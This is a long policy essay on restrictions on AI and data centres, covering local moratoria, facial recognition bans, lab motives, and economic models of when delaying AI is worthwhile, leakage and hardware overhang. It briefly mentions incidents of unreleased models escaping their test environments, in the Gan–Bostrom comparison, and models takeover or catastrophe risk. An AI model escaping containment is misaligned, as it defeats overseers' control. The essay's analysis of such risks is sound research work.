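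The pressure to restrict data centres comes mostly from residents. Rauh, Reece and Simko (2026), in *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing*, used a language model to classify the tone of discussions about data centres at 1,707 local government meetings. Positive discussion exceeded negative by nearly 25 percentage points when only officials spoke, but negative discussion exceeded positive by about 60 points when members of the public did most of the talking. Officials seem to be restricting data centres even though they like them more than their constituents do. This is consistent both with fear of blame and with a belief that voters should get what they want.

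Miklian counts 42 ballot questions about data centres on November 3, 2026, and the restrictive side won all of them, with between 60% and 88% of the vote. Hunter lists 47 measures, in which voters approved 33 of 34 restrictions and rejected all 13 measures that favoured development. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). Both Republican and Democratic towns opposed data centres. In Trenton, Ohio, where Donald Trump won 77% of the two-party vote in 2024, 80% took the restrictive side. In Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris won 65%, 82% did. Officials' fear of blame can't explain how people vote in private, although places that hold such votes probably have unusually strong opposition.

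The voters may have judged their own interests correctly. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) notes that a very large data centre may employ only 50 to 150 permanent workers, while making constant noise and using enormous amounts of electricity. Most of the people who benefit from the AI it runs live elsewhere. A town can therefore be right to refuse a data centre even if the country loses when every town refuses. Refusal hurts developers, landowners who hoped to sell, and users of AI, few of whom vote in the town. This fits the view that local officials serve the public, if the public means only their own residents.

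State and federal officials, who answer to more of the people who benefit from data centres, have been less willing than local officials to restrict them. New York's governor imposed the first statewide moratorium in July 2026. According to Jackson and Bernard's *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (2026), it covers data centres that draw at least 50 megawatts and lasts up to a year while the state writes rules. But Maine's governor vetoed a similar bill because it would have blocked a project with strong local support, Tech Policy Press' *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States* reports. West Virginia has forbidden its towns and counties to limit data centres at all. President Trump wrote that communities opposing data centres would "end up being backwards and poor".

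The text of a moratorium is not always a good guide to the motives behind it. Bommarito examined 348 texts, including some aimed at solar farms and battery storage, and found that 59% never defined what they were pausing. The omissions may reflect haste, or the lack of specialist lawyers in many small towns. Birmingham, Alabama, paused applications for new large data centres but let two projects already seeking permits continue. The city may have wanted to appear tough without stopping anything, or to avoid the compensation it could owe for freezing an approved project.

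The absence of a moratorium can be just as misleading, because a government may lack the power to impose one. In a December 2025 poll for Caltech, Texans and Michiganders were about equally likely to support a statewide ban, yet one Texas county had a ban compared with 12 in Michigan. Texas counties have little power over land use. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, concluded that state law did not allow it to impose a moratorium.

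How these pauses end will give more evidence of councils' motives. Mason, Michigan, lifted a 90-day moratorium after less than five weeks, once it had adopted new zoning rules. Baltimore County required its planning board to deliver a study by October 2026, as S&P Global (2026) reports. Both actions are what one would expect from councils that wanted time to learn. Other councils have kept renewing their pauses, and Hunter found at least 25 that had been extended. Many more expire between December 2026 and the summer of 2027.

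### Facial recognition

In 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other agencies from using facial recognition. The ban did not apply to private companies. Civil liberties groups such as the EFF campaigned for bans like this one, which they saw as necessary to prevent covert mass surveillance. Police and the companies that sold the software opposed the bans.

Distrust of the police seems to have motivated bans on facial recognition more than any particular failure of the software. Councillors in Springfield, Massachusetts, sought a ban although the police had no plans to use the technology, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why some cities and states ban facial recognition technology*. The city had paid millions of dollars in lawsuits over police misconduct. Minneapolis passed its ban unanimously in February 2021, nine months after a police officer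 there murdered George Floyd. Virginia's ban had a more specific trigger. Police in Norfolk and Virginia Beach had used a facial recognition service without telling city leaders, CPO Magazine reports.

Cities stopped banning facial recognition when violent crime became the bigger public worry. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts roughly 18 city bans by the end of 2020, five more in 2021, and none in 2022 or 2023. The New Orleans council passed its ban 6 to 1 in 2020. Homicide reports there over two years rose 67% from the previous two, and the police chief asked the council to repeal the ban. In July 2022 the council voted 4 to 2 to let officers use the software for serious violent crimes with a superior's approval. Virginia also loosened its ban that month. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022)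 attributes the change partly to more lobbying by developers.

The reversals contradict the prediction that bans outlast the scare because officials are afraid to lift them. Fear of blame may still have played a part, because once murders had risen, voters could blame a councillor for keeping the ban. A councillor who cared only about public safety might also have changed their mind, since going without the software now seemed more dangerous. Companies wanted to sell it in either case. Rising crime was evidently not enough on its own to reverse a ban, because homicides rose across the country and most cities kept theirs.

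Officials with similar worries can also choose different rules. In late 2026 San Diego's council ended a surveillance camera programme (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams*). Three weeks later Atlanta's council instead required a public inventory of the city's surveillance technology (Toone, 2026, *Atlanta City Council passes surveillance oversight ordinance*).

### Waymo and campaigns for human operators

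On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several of the cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, published by Fortune that month, reports that the cars kept running on city streets and that Waymo said nobody was hurt. Under the order, Waymo loses business and its passengers lose time. The order covers one company on one kind of road and followed a safety failure there, so it fits the public-interest explanation well. But the incident was also embarrassing and easy to understand, so regulators worried about blame might have done the same. If safety is the reason, the state should lift the order once Waymo shows it has fixed the fault.

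The Teamsters' campaign for a person in every autonomous truck has a more obvious economic motive. Freight companies and their customers would pay for the jobs it protects. Because California's AB 316 was meant to protect those jobs as well as safety, proof that the trucks were safe might not have been enough to end the requirement. Autonomous vehicle companies opposed the bill. The legislature passed AB 316 and its successor, but Newsom vetoed both, which shows that a well-organised group can win over a legislature and still fail to get its bill enacted.

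Professional bodies have had more success. The California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120, the law that lets only clinicians make insurers' decisions to refuse care, and the Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers supported the state's ban on AI therapy. Neither law expires once the software becomes good enough. Both protect their supporters' authority or income, as Stigler's theory would predict. But doctors and social workers also see patients harmed by bad decisions, and would have reason to support these laws even if they gained nothing. A few successful campaigns aren't enough evidence to tell the two motives apart, particularly since failed ones get less attention.

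### The attempt to freeze state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. States had introduced hundreds of AI bills, and technology companies complained that they could not follow fifty different sets of rules. Senator Ted Cruz led the effort in the Senate. Governors and attorneys general from both parties opposed the freeze, as did child safety groups. The freeze would have hurt the people whom state laws protect, such as job applicants and children. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from the bill.

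The White House then tried to bypass Congress. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous.

Of all these cases, the 2025 freeze on state AI laws is the clearest example of officials favouring speed. Companies have a legitimate complaint about conflicting state laws, but a federal standard would have addressed it, and the freeze did not include one. The Senate vote also shows that industry support is not always enough to pass a measure. The 99 senators who opposed the freeze had many reasons, including states' rights, so the vote is not evidence that they all wanted strict AI rules.

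### Polls, money and Congress

The bill that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026 to halt data centre construction was a response to the speed of the building boom rather than to an accident. Sanders said a pause would "give democracy a chance to catch up", in a post that *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) quotes from a collection of Reddit discussions. The burden would have fallen on AI companies, builders and users. According to Leicht, the Republican senator Josh Hawley expressed some sympathy with the sponsors' concerns, but moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the idea within hours. The bill has not passed. Sponsors lose almost nothing by introducing a bill with little chance of passing, so this one is weak evidence of whether they were sincere.

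Leicht predicted that moderates would distinguish themselves by condemning a pause, and gave Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan as an example of a moderate with a quite different approach. In December, however, Slotkin called for a moratorium on advanced AI projects (McNamara 2026, *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects*). Her seat is not up for election until 2030, so short-term electoral pressure is a poor explanation unless she plans to run for another office.

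Polls show broad support for some kind of restriction. The table uses the pollsters' or news reports' summaries of the questions. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* surveyed more than 3,200 adults. The Gallup results come from Hunter, and the Quinnipiac results come from Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

| Pollster | Subject of the question | Result |
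|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March 2026 | Building AI data centres in your local area | 71% opposed, including 48% strongly |
| University of Virginia | How you would feel about a data centre being built in your local community | 65% opposed, fewer than 20% in favour |
| Quinnipiac | Whether the US should establish safety guardrails for AI systems | 91% yes |
| Quinnipiac | Whether you trust the leaders of AI companies | 74% no |
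| Quinnipiac | Whether AI will do more harm or good in your day-to-day life | More than half said more harm |

"Guardrails" could mean anything from an audit to a ban, and the word doesn't suggest any trade-offs. The 91% therefore includes people who would disagree about nearly every bill. The data centre questions are more specific, and the November votes confirm the answers. But opposing a nearby data centre is different from wanting to slow frontier AI, and none of these questions measures how much people would give up for either.

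Despite the 91%, Congress has passed no restriction on frontier AI. According to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026), the only action it could plausibly take before the midterms was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs. In December Trump signed a law that speeds up federal permits for power plants and, to some extent, data centres. This fits the view that governments favour speed. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Congress often fails to act even when most members want to. Its members also disagree about whether to audit AI, slow it or ban parts of it.

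Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican who is leaving Congress, says technology executives write their own rules and fund the politicians who pass them. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It first targeted Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. Meta also set up its own political groups. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

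This spending shows what the donors wanted, but not whether it changed any votes. Candidates who opposed data centres could still win. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa called for a moratorium and won the governorship (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). The election was also about many other issues, so the result does not show that her call for a moratorium helped her.

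### Why the large labs might support pacing

In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) observes of the response to Amodei's first essay that the big AI labs rarely agree on anything so important. Competitors would want to slow down together whether they feared a dangerous race or wanted to spend less on training without losing customers to one another.

Amodei's other proposals also fit both motives. Newsweek reports that he would accept a verifiable pause if it were "truly global" and included China, but thinks that unlikely. He also wants tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. These measures would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. They would also give American labs more time to slow down without losing their lead, which is the reason Amodei gives.

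Some evidence counts against the idea that labs mainly want to keep out small competitors. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, whose main duties apply only to large developers. A company seeking protection from start-ups would prefer a licence requirement for all developers, including small ones. Anthropic's 14-day wait also binds only Anthropic. But two weeks is a short delay, and the company may gain more from a reputation for caution than it loses by waiting.

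OpenAI's position is harder to interpret. Brockman gave money to Leading the Future, then co-signed the November 2026 essay calling for limits on superintelligence. He may have changed his mind as the models improved, or he may want national rules while opposing state ones. The essay may also have been meant to head off something stricter. Leading the Future's next round of spending should help show which explanation is right, particularly if the group opposes candidates who support the limits OpenAI says it wants.

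Better evidence would come from cases where safety and profit conflict. A company's lobbying on the text of a bill is stronger evidence than its chief executive's essays, and a commitment is stronger evidence if the company keeps it after falling behind a competitor. The longer waiting period that Amodei wants the law to impose would be a good test. The lab with the best unreleased model would lose the most from waiting, so a lab that took the lead and still lobbied for the rule would probably be sincere.

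## When a delay is worth its cost

A lab can sincerely want to delay an AI system and still be wrong that the delay is worthwhile. Waiting postpones whatever good the system would do, and makes it safer only if people use the time to learn or prepare. Several economists have tried to work out when waiting is worthwhile, and they disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about how people learn and what they stand to lose.

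### The simplest case

Suppose an AI system would be worth $100 million a year for ten years if it is safe. There is a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw, in which case it brings no benefit and does $5 billion of permanent damage. In millions of dollars, releasing it now is worth

*0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 5,000 = 400*

The company could instead spend a year on a study that is certain to find any flaw. It would then release the system only if it was safe, with nine years of benefits left:

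*0.9 × 900 = 810*

The difference of 410 is the option value of waiting for the study. All of it comes from what the company learns. If the company waited a year and learned nothing, it would face the same gamble with a year less of benefits, and that gamble is worth only 310.

Even an imperfect study can justify waiting. Waiting means losing 90 in expected benefits, and a perfect study would avoid 500 in expected harm, so waiting is worthwhile if the study has more than a 90/500 = 18% chance of finding the flaw. In general, waiting is worthwhile when the expected harm that people avoid by learning or preparing exceeds the benefits they postpone.

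The answer can change if the flaw appears only when people use the system, or if people can undo the harm. The table adds a third choice, a year's trial with 5% of users, which reveals the flaw while causing 5% of the harm.

| | Release to everyone | Wait a year | Trial with 5% of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A study finds the flaw; the damage is permanent | 400 | 810 | 790 |
| Only use reveals the flaw; the damage is permanent | 400 | 310 | 790 |
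| Only use reveals the flaw; the company can stop the damage at $200 million | 880 | 790 | 814 |

Waiting is more valuable when the harm would be irreversible, because nobody can correct the mistake later. But if people can discover the flaw only by using the system, waiting is worse than either a small trial or an immediate release, whether or not the damage is permanent. In that case, a small trial is best if the damage would be permanent, and an immediate release is best if the company can stop the damage.

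### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a problem like the one in the first row in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology speeds up growth in many sectors but may turn out to be harmful. Society learns over time whether it is harmful, at a rate that doesn't depend on how widely people use it. Sectors that have already adopted the technology may be unable to switch back. The best policy is to adopt it gradually at first, and usually to speed up as harm comes to seem less likely. If the damage would be large and would grow with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly, because society has more to lose.

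In *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025), Joshua Gans instead assumes that regulators learn about harms from real use. Slow adoption then slows learning too, so the best policy is generally to adopt AI faster and respond to problems as they appear. The case for speed is stronger if people can stop using the technology once they discover the harm.

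These results don't contradict each other, because some harms are easier to study before release than others. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model helps people make a weapon, but they may not discover how a chatbot affects lonely teenagers until many of them have used it.

A regulator often has to deal with both kinds of learning at once, and may not know what the company knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, consider which rule would do best in the worst case. Their answer is an adjustable speed limit, a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology in each period. The regulator moves the cap as new information arrives. Their theorem rests on several assumptions:

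- The technology is either good or bad for society. If it is good, more of it is always better, and if it is bad, less is always better.
- Nobody can scale it back down afterwards.
- The company knows at least as much as the regulator.
- The company is more eager than society, because it captures an outsized share of the gains or bears too little of the harm.
- The regulator can see how far the company has scaled up, and the company obeys the cap.

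The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself. If the company moves as fast as the cap allows, society does as well as the regulator's information permits. An eager company would move more slowly only if it had bad news or expected to learn something worth waiting for, and then society would gain from its caution too. A tax might work better for a particular company, but to set it, the regulator would have to know what that company knows and wants.

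Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only rule that offers this guarantee and that a regulator would never have reason to replace later. This matters for AI because a company may ignore a limit it expects the government to abandon.

The theorem supports speed limits as a type of rule, but to set the limit, a regulator would still have to estimate the danger and how quickly people would learn about it. The first assumption also fits AI poorly, since the same model can be good for medicine and bad for computer security. However, Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the result to a technology that can turn from bad to good while people develop safeguards. Developing safeguards is the main reason AI companies give for wanting more time.

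### From monthly danger to total danger

Economists usually describe the danger of a catastrophe as a hazard rate, meaning the chance per month that it happens if it has not happened already. Adding up the hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is

*P = 1 − e^(−H)*

A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to *H* = 0.12, for example, which gives a probability of about 11%. For large hazards, the two numbers are much further apart. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to *H* = 1.386, and halving the hazard does not halve the chance:

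| Times the hazard is halved | *H* | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.347 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.173 | 16% |
| 4 | 0.087 | 8% |

In *The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk* (2024), Charles Jones uses a hazard of this kind to ask how much danger is worth accepting for economic growth. In his main example, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual chance of killing everyone. A society can run the AI for as long as it likes before switching it off for good.

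Jones assumes that a year of life is initially worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of death is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of a year's consumption. People gain 10% from running the AI, so they should run it. As they grow richer, they care less about further consumption and more about staying alive. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the 1% risk then cancels the 10% gain.

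How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its appeal. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing, they should run it for 40 years. Their consumption would rise about 55-fold, and they would accept a 1 − e^(−0.4) ≈ 33% chance of extinction. If extra wealth loses its appeal faster, as another common assumption has it, they should stop after about four and a half years, at a risk of about 4%.

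According to a survey of earlier work in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Jones also found that people should accept far more risk if AI lowers death rates too, because there are then lives to gain as well as lose.

In Jones's illustration the danger is the same every year, so people learn nothing by waiting and a delay has no option value. Anyone who thinks safety research can reduce the danger needs a different model.

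### Li Gan's model of safety research

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates two kinds of danger. State hazard comes from operating a capable system, and it builds up over time because each month of operation is another chance for harm. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances rather than how fast.

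Slower development leaves the total step hazard unchanged and adds state hazard, because the lab spends longer at each level of capability. A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but the existing model remains dangerous. Delay therefore has to pay for itself, usually through safety research. In Gan's model, research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, that reduces both kinds of danger:

*monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)*

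Gan's scenario covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. About three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when the models are strongest and progress is fastest.

A regulator in this scenario wants to promise that the hazard will not exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies, which is close to the AI Futures Project's proposed cap. It also wants to promise that no advance in capability will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot overtake.

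Without any safety research, the state hazard of the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. If labs devoted all of their computing power to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 for normal development and 12 for delay. If the research is less than 17.2/30 ≈ 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

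To find a policy that works, Gan has the lab stop advancing capability for the first 12 months and use all its computing power for safety research. After that, the lab follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so it can keep to the original pace with an eighth of it instead of half. It uses the rest for safety research. Customers get no AI services until month 30.

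This policy delivers both promised results as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. At that level, which Gan calls the policy's productivity bound, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. The 75% chance at full speed was calculated with Gan's original, higher productivity, so comparing the two figures understates the policy's advantage.

Customers lose all of the value of AI services in the first two years, but only 13% over five years, because most of the value comes later, when the models are better and computing power is more plentiful. Gan does not discount the value of future services for the chance that nobody survives to use them. Doing so would lower the estimated loss from the delay.

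### If safety research is a third as productive

If safety research is only a third as productive as Gan assumes, bringing the final model under the ceiling would take at least 3 × 17.2 ≈ 52 months. The deadline allows only 30, so the regulator would have to break its promise on either the ceiling or the deadline.

If the regulator keeps the deadline and the lab follows the same policy as before, Gan's formulas give about a 49% chance of catastrophe, compared with about 97% at full speed. The hazard at the end of the period is nearly 12 times the ceiling. A year's delay is still well worth having in this case, but the result is not safe.

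Keeping the ceiling but dropping the deadline may reduce the risk only slightly, or even increase it. Gan simulates a lab that slows down only as much as it must to stay under the ceiling. If research is half as productive as assumed, the lab finishes almost 33 months late and the chance of catastrophe is 88%, compared with 94% at full speed. If research is a quarter as productive, the delay is 76 months and the risk is 98.6%, compared with 97.9% at full speed. A low monthly hazard can add up to more danger than a high one if it lasts long enough. Even if the lab finishes within the 30 months, the ceiling by itself guarantees only that the total risk stays below 77%.

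The date of a pause matters as well as its length. For a short pause after which the lab continues as before, Gan gives the value of an extra month as

*knowledge gained × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still*

At the start of the scenario this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117, so a month's pause removes about a twelfth of the total hazard. The value falls as the lab advances, because the existing model becomes more dangerous and there is less future danger for new knowledge to reduce. After month 15.9, this kind of pause adds more hazard than it removes.

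In one case, a pause helps even though researchers learn nothing from it. If computing power keeps growing, a lab that stops for a year at the start can then move through the later, more dangerous stages faster. This lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly five percentage points. But it assumes that the risk at each step rises no faster than the speed of progress, and many people fear that a sudden leap after a pause would be more dangerous than steady progress.

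All of these results depend on judgements, not measurements. Gan took the 75%, the 18 months and the 12-month lead from the AI Futures Project's worked example. The assumed productivity of safety research comes from the project's judgement that a good safety regime, which Gan represents as a year's pause, would cut the risk to 40%. Others think the danger is much smaller. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. If the full-speed risk is lower and the regulator tightens the ceiling in proportion, research still has to be 0.57 times as productive as assumed, but each month of delay would prevent less harm.

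### Bostrom's case for not waiting long

Most people who want to slow AI compare its development to gambling with everyone's lives. Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure ageing. He deliberately counts only the interests of people alive today, who have an average of about 40 years left. If AI could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old permanently, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately would then give them longer lives on average than never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below

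*1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%*

A society can also launch later. Bostrom assumes that safety work reduces the risk by a constant percentage each year while people continue to die of other causes. His formula for the best launch date implies a simple rule, which is to wait until the risk has fallen to

*(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)*

Here *m₀* is today's annual death rate of 2.5%, *m₁* is the death rate after a successful launch, about 0.07%, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, people should launch once the risk falls to about 19%. They would wait eight months if it started at 20%, and more than nine years if it started at 50%. If safety work cuts the risk by only 1% a year, they should launch at 69%, because waiting longer would cause more deaths than it prevented.

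Bostrom's more elaborate versions can favour a later or an earlier launch. If people care 3% less about each year further into the future, the delay grows from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good as life today, they should launch at once. Giving extra weight to the worst-off also favours an earlier launch, because the old and the ill are less able to wait. Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore favours developing AI quickly and pausing just before full deployment, often for months or a few years. He calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

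Tests add option value because people can decide when to launch after seeing the results. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, tests lengthen the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and reduce the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, although the average risk rises slightly, because a system that keeps passing can be launched sooner. Bostrom says tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

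A long delay could be more attractive if doctors could slow ageing without superintelligence, because fewer people would die while waiting. Bostrom examines this case but does not estimate how likely it is, so his basic results probably make waiting look somewhat worse than it is.

### Who gets a say

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström responds that Bostrom has left out most of what people care about. He objects that the calculation ignores future generations, and that few people would accept even a 1% risk of everyone dying in exchange for a chance to live for a thousand years. He also thinks it would be wrong to take such a risk without consent. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he suggests requiring the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

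Bostrom said that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström finds this too convenient, because Bostrom chose to publish this calculation first and leave the interests of future generations for later work. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that the interests of people alive today may be one part of a more complete moral view, and that a surgical patient makes the final decision but still benefits from knowing the odds. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not answer the objection about consent, because those who build AI can impose the risks of superintelligence on everyone else.

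The best delay is much longer when future generations count. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) considers the survival of humanity as a whole, so the risk of other catastrophes that could destroy humanity is a reason to hurry, but ordinary deaths are not. If that risk is 0.1% a year, the starting risk from AI is 20%, and safety work cuts the AI risk by 10% a year, humanity maximises its chance of survival by waiting about 29 years, until the AI risk is below 1%. Bostrom's basic model gives a delay of eight months for the same AI risk and rate of safety progress.

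Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. It could be rational if other dangers were greater than 0.1% a year, for example, or if safety research stalled. Binder also observes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept higher risks than humanity as a whole. A company's elderly founders might therefore want to launch long before doing so was in their grandchildren's interests.

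### The quantities behind the disagreement

The table compares the models by what they assume and what follows.

| Model | What waiting brings | What waiting costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Knowledge of harms | Lost productivity | Adopt gradually, then usually faster |
| Joshua Gans | Little, because people learn from use | Benefits and knowledge | Generally adopt faster, especially if reversible |
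| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Some knowledge; use brings more | Benefits and some knowledge | Adjustable speed limit |
| Jones | Nothing, because the risk is constant | Lost growth | Run AI until the risk outweighs the growth |
| Binder | A safer launch | Exposure to other catastrophes | Accept perhaps a few percent risk |
| Gan | Safety knowledge | Services and continuing danger | Usually pause early |
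| Bostrom | A safer launch | Deaths from other causes | Usually pause briefly and late |

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends most on how quickly safety research reduces risk, but faster research does not always justify a longer delay. In Bostrom's basic model, with a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is zero if research cuts the risk by 1% a year, 9.4 years if it cuts it by 10% a year, and 1.7 years if it cuts it by 90% a year. Waiting does little good when research makes almost no progress, and a short delay is enough when progress is very fast.

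The value of a delay also depends on how much of today's research will still apply to stronger models. If half of that knowledge became useless by the end of Gan's scenario, research would have to be 1.07 times as productive as Gan assumes for the year-long policy to work, up from 0.69 times. If research also tripled in productivity as models improved, the best time to start a 12-month pause would move from the beginning of the scenario to about month nine. Amodei's claim that researchers can learn far more from today's models than they could from those of 2023 is an argument for pausing later.

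Gan and Bostrom disagree about timing partly because they make different assumptions about the danger of a finished but undeployed system. In Bostrom's basic model, AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch, so a lab can safely hold the system back while it runs tests. In Gan's model, the system is dangerous whenever it operates, so the risk of holding it for long near the end of development can outweigh what researchers learn. The incidents in which unreleased models escaped their test environments suggest that holding a system back is not always safe, though they don't show how dangerous it would be with a much stronger model.

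Better research could narrow the uncertainty about all of these quantities, but it could not settle how much future generations count or how much risk people should accept for greater wealth or longer lives.

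## Whether a restriction stops an activity or moves it elsewhere

Most of the models in the last section describe a single lab or society that decides when to go ahead. In practice, others can go ahead while it waits, and leakage can cancel some or all of a restriction's effect. Suppose a share *L* of the restricted activity moves elsewhere, where it does *k* times as much harm as before. The restriction then removes this share of the harm:

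*1 − L × k*

If 40% of the activity moves elsewhere and becomes twice as harmful, and the rest stops, the restriction reduces total harm by only 20%. If 60% moves, total harm rises by 20%.

Leakage, where a restricted activity moves elsewhere, matters less when the harm is local. A town that refuses a data centre avoids the noise even if the developer builds in the next county. But if people lose control of a frontier model, it hardly matters which country built it.

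### Belrose's warning

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose made the best-known early case that people would get around a pause. Users of a blocked service can disguise their location, as some Italians did in 2023, but Belrose worried more about developers. She argued that illegal labs in a country with a pause could keep working by renting computers abroad. The researchers who cared least about safety would be the most willing to join foreign labs, and foreign governments would court investment to get ahead. Legal labs would look for gaps in the rules, for instance by building models just below the size limit that used computing power more efficiently.

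Belrose predicted that the work would move to less careful people, which would make *k* in the formula well above 1. The essay has no data on how many researchers or labs would move.

Belrose also objects to a worldwide pause, which would keep development from moving elsewhere, because a global authority strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. This objection is weaker against a treaty with inspections than against a world government. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's nuclear sites without creating a world government, although AI chips have far more ordinary uses than warheads do.

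### Computing power that builds up during a pause

Belrose also feared that AI capability would jump suddenly when a pause ended, leaving researchers little time to notice and fix problems. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, if a pause stopped training but not chip design, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. When the pause ended, labs could use all of that improvement, known as a "hardware overhang", at once.

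The size of the jump depends on whether progress resumes at its old rate or catches up to where it would have been without the pause. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for Overhang* (2023) places the answer between the two without specifying where.

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for overhang, or unusually fast progress after a pause, and found only one partial example, the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted record attempts in 1939, but engineers continued to develop jet engines for aircraft. After a record-breaking car first used a jet engine in 1963, speeds rose very quickly for two years, though they did not quite return to the old trend.

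Heninger suggests several reasons why such jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. American scientists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, for instance, and replaced the ban with strict guidelines a year later. A ban also drives away investors and talented students. In the case of AI, companies buy so many chips that a pause would slow chip development too.

One reader of AI Impacts objected that AI may differ from these other technologies because computing power is its main bottleneck. This is a good objection, and it makes the historical record weaker evidence about AI, despite the several hundred graphs. In a discussion of *Against argument from overhang risk*, one writer took today's chip shortage as strong evidence against a sharp jump after a pause, while another replied that chipmakers would have years to produce better chips in the meantime.

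Estimates of how much computing power would build up during a pause differ widely. At Belrose's rate, a dollar would buy 2.3 times as much computing power after three years. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months, which would multiply it by 64 over the same period. The larger figure includes growth in companies' spending on chips. If a pause scared off investors, as Heninger expects, much of that spending would stop. But under the halts now under discussion, companies could still sell access to their existing models, so they would have good reason to keep buying chips.

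### When two rivals would both rather halt

Critics of a pause often argue that each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to work out when this is true. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to halt and put safety first. If the outcome is safe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If people lose control of the AI, both states lose *C*. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that people lose control.

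A state sticks to a mutual halt if

*C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − p) − 1*

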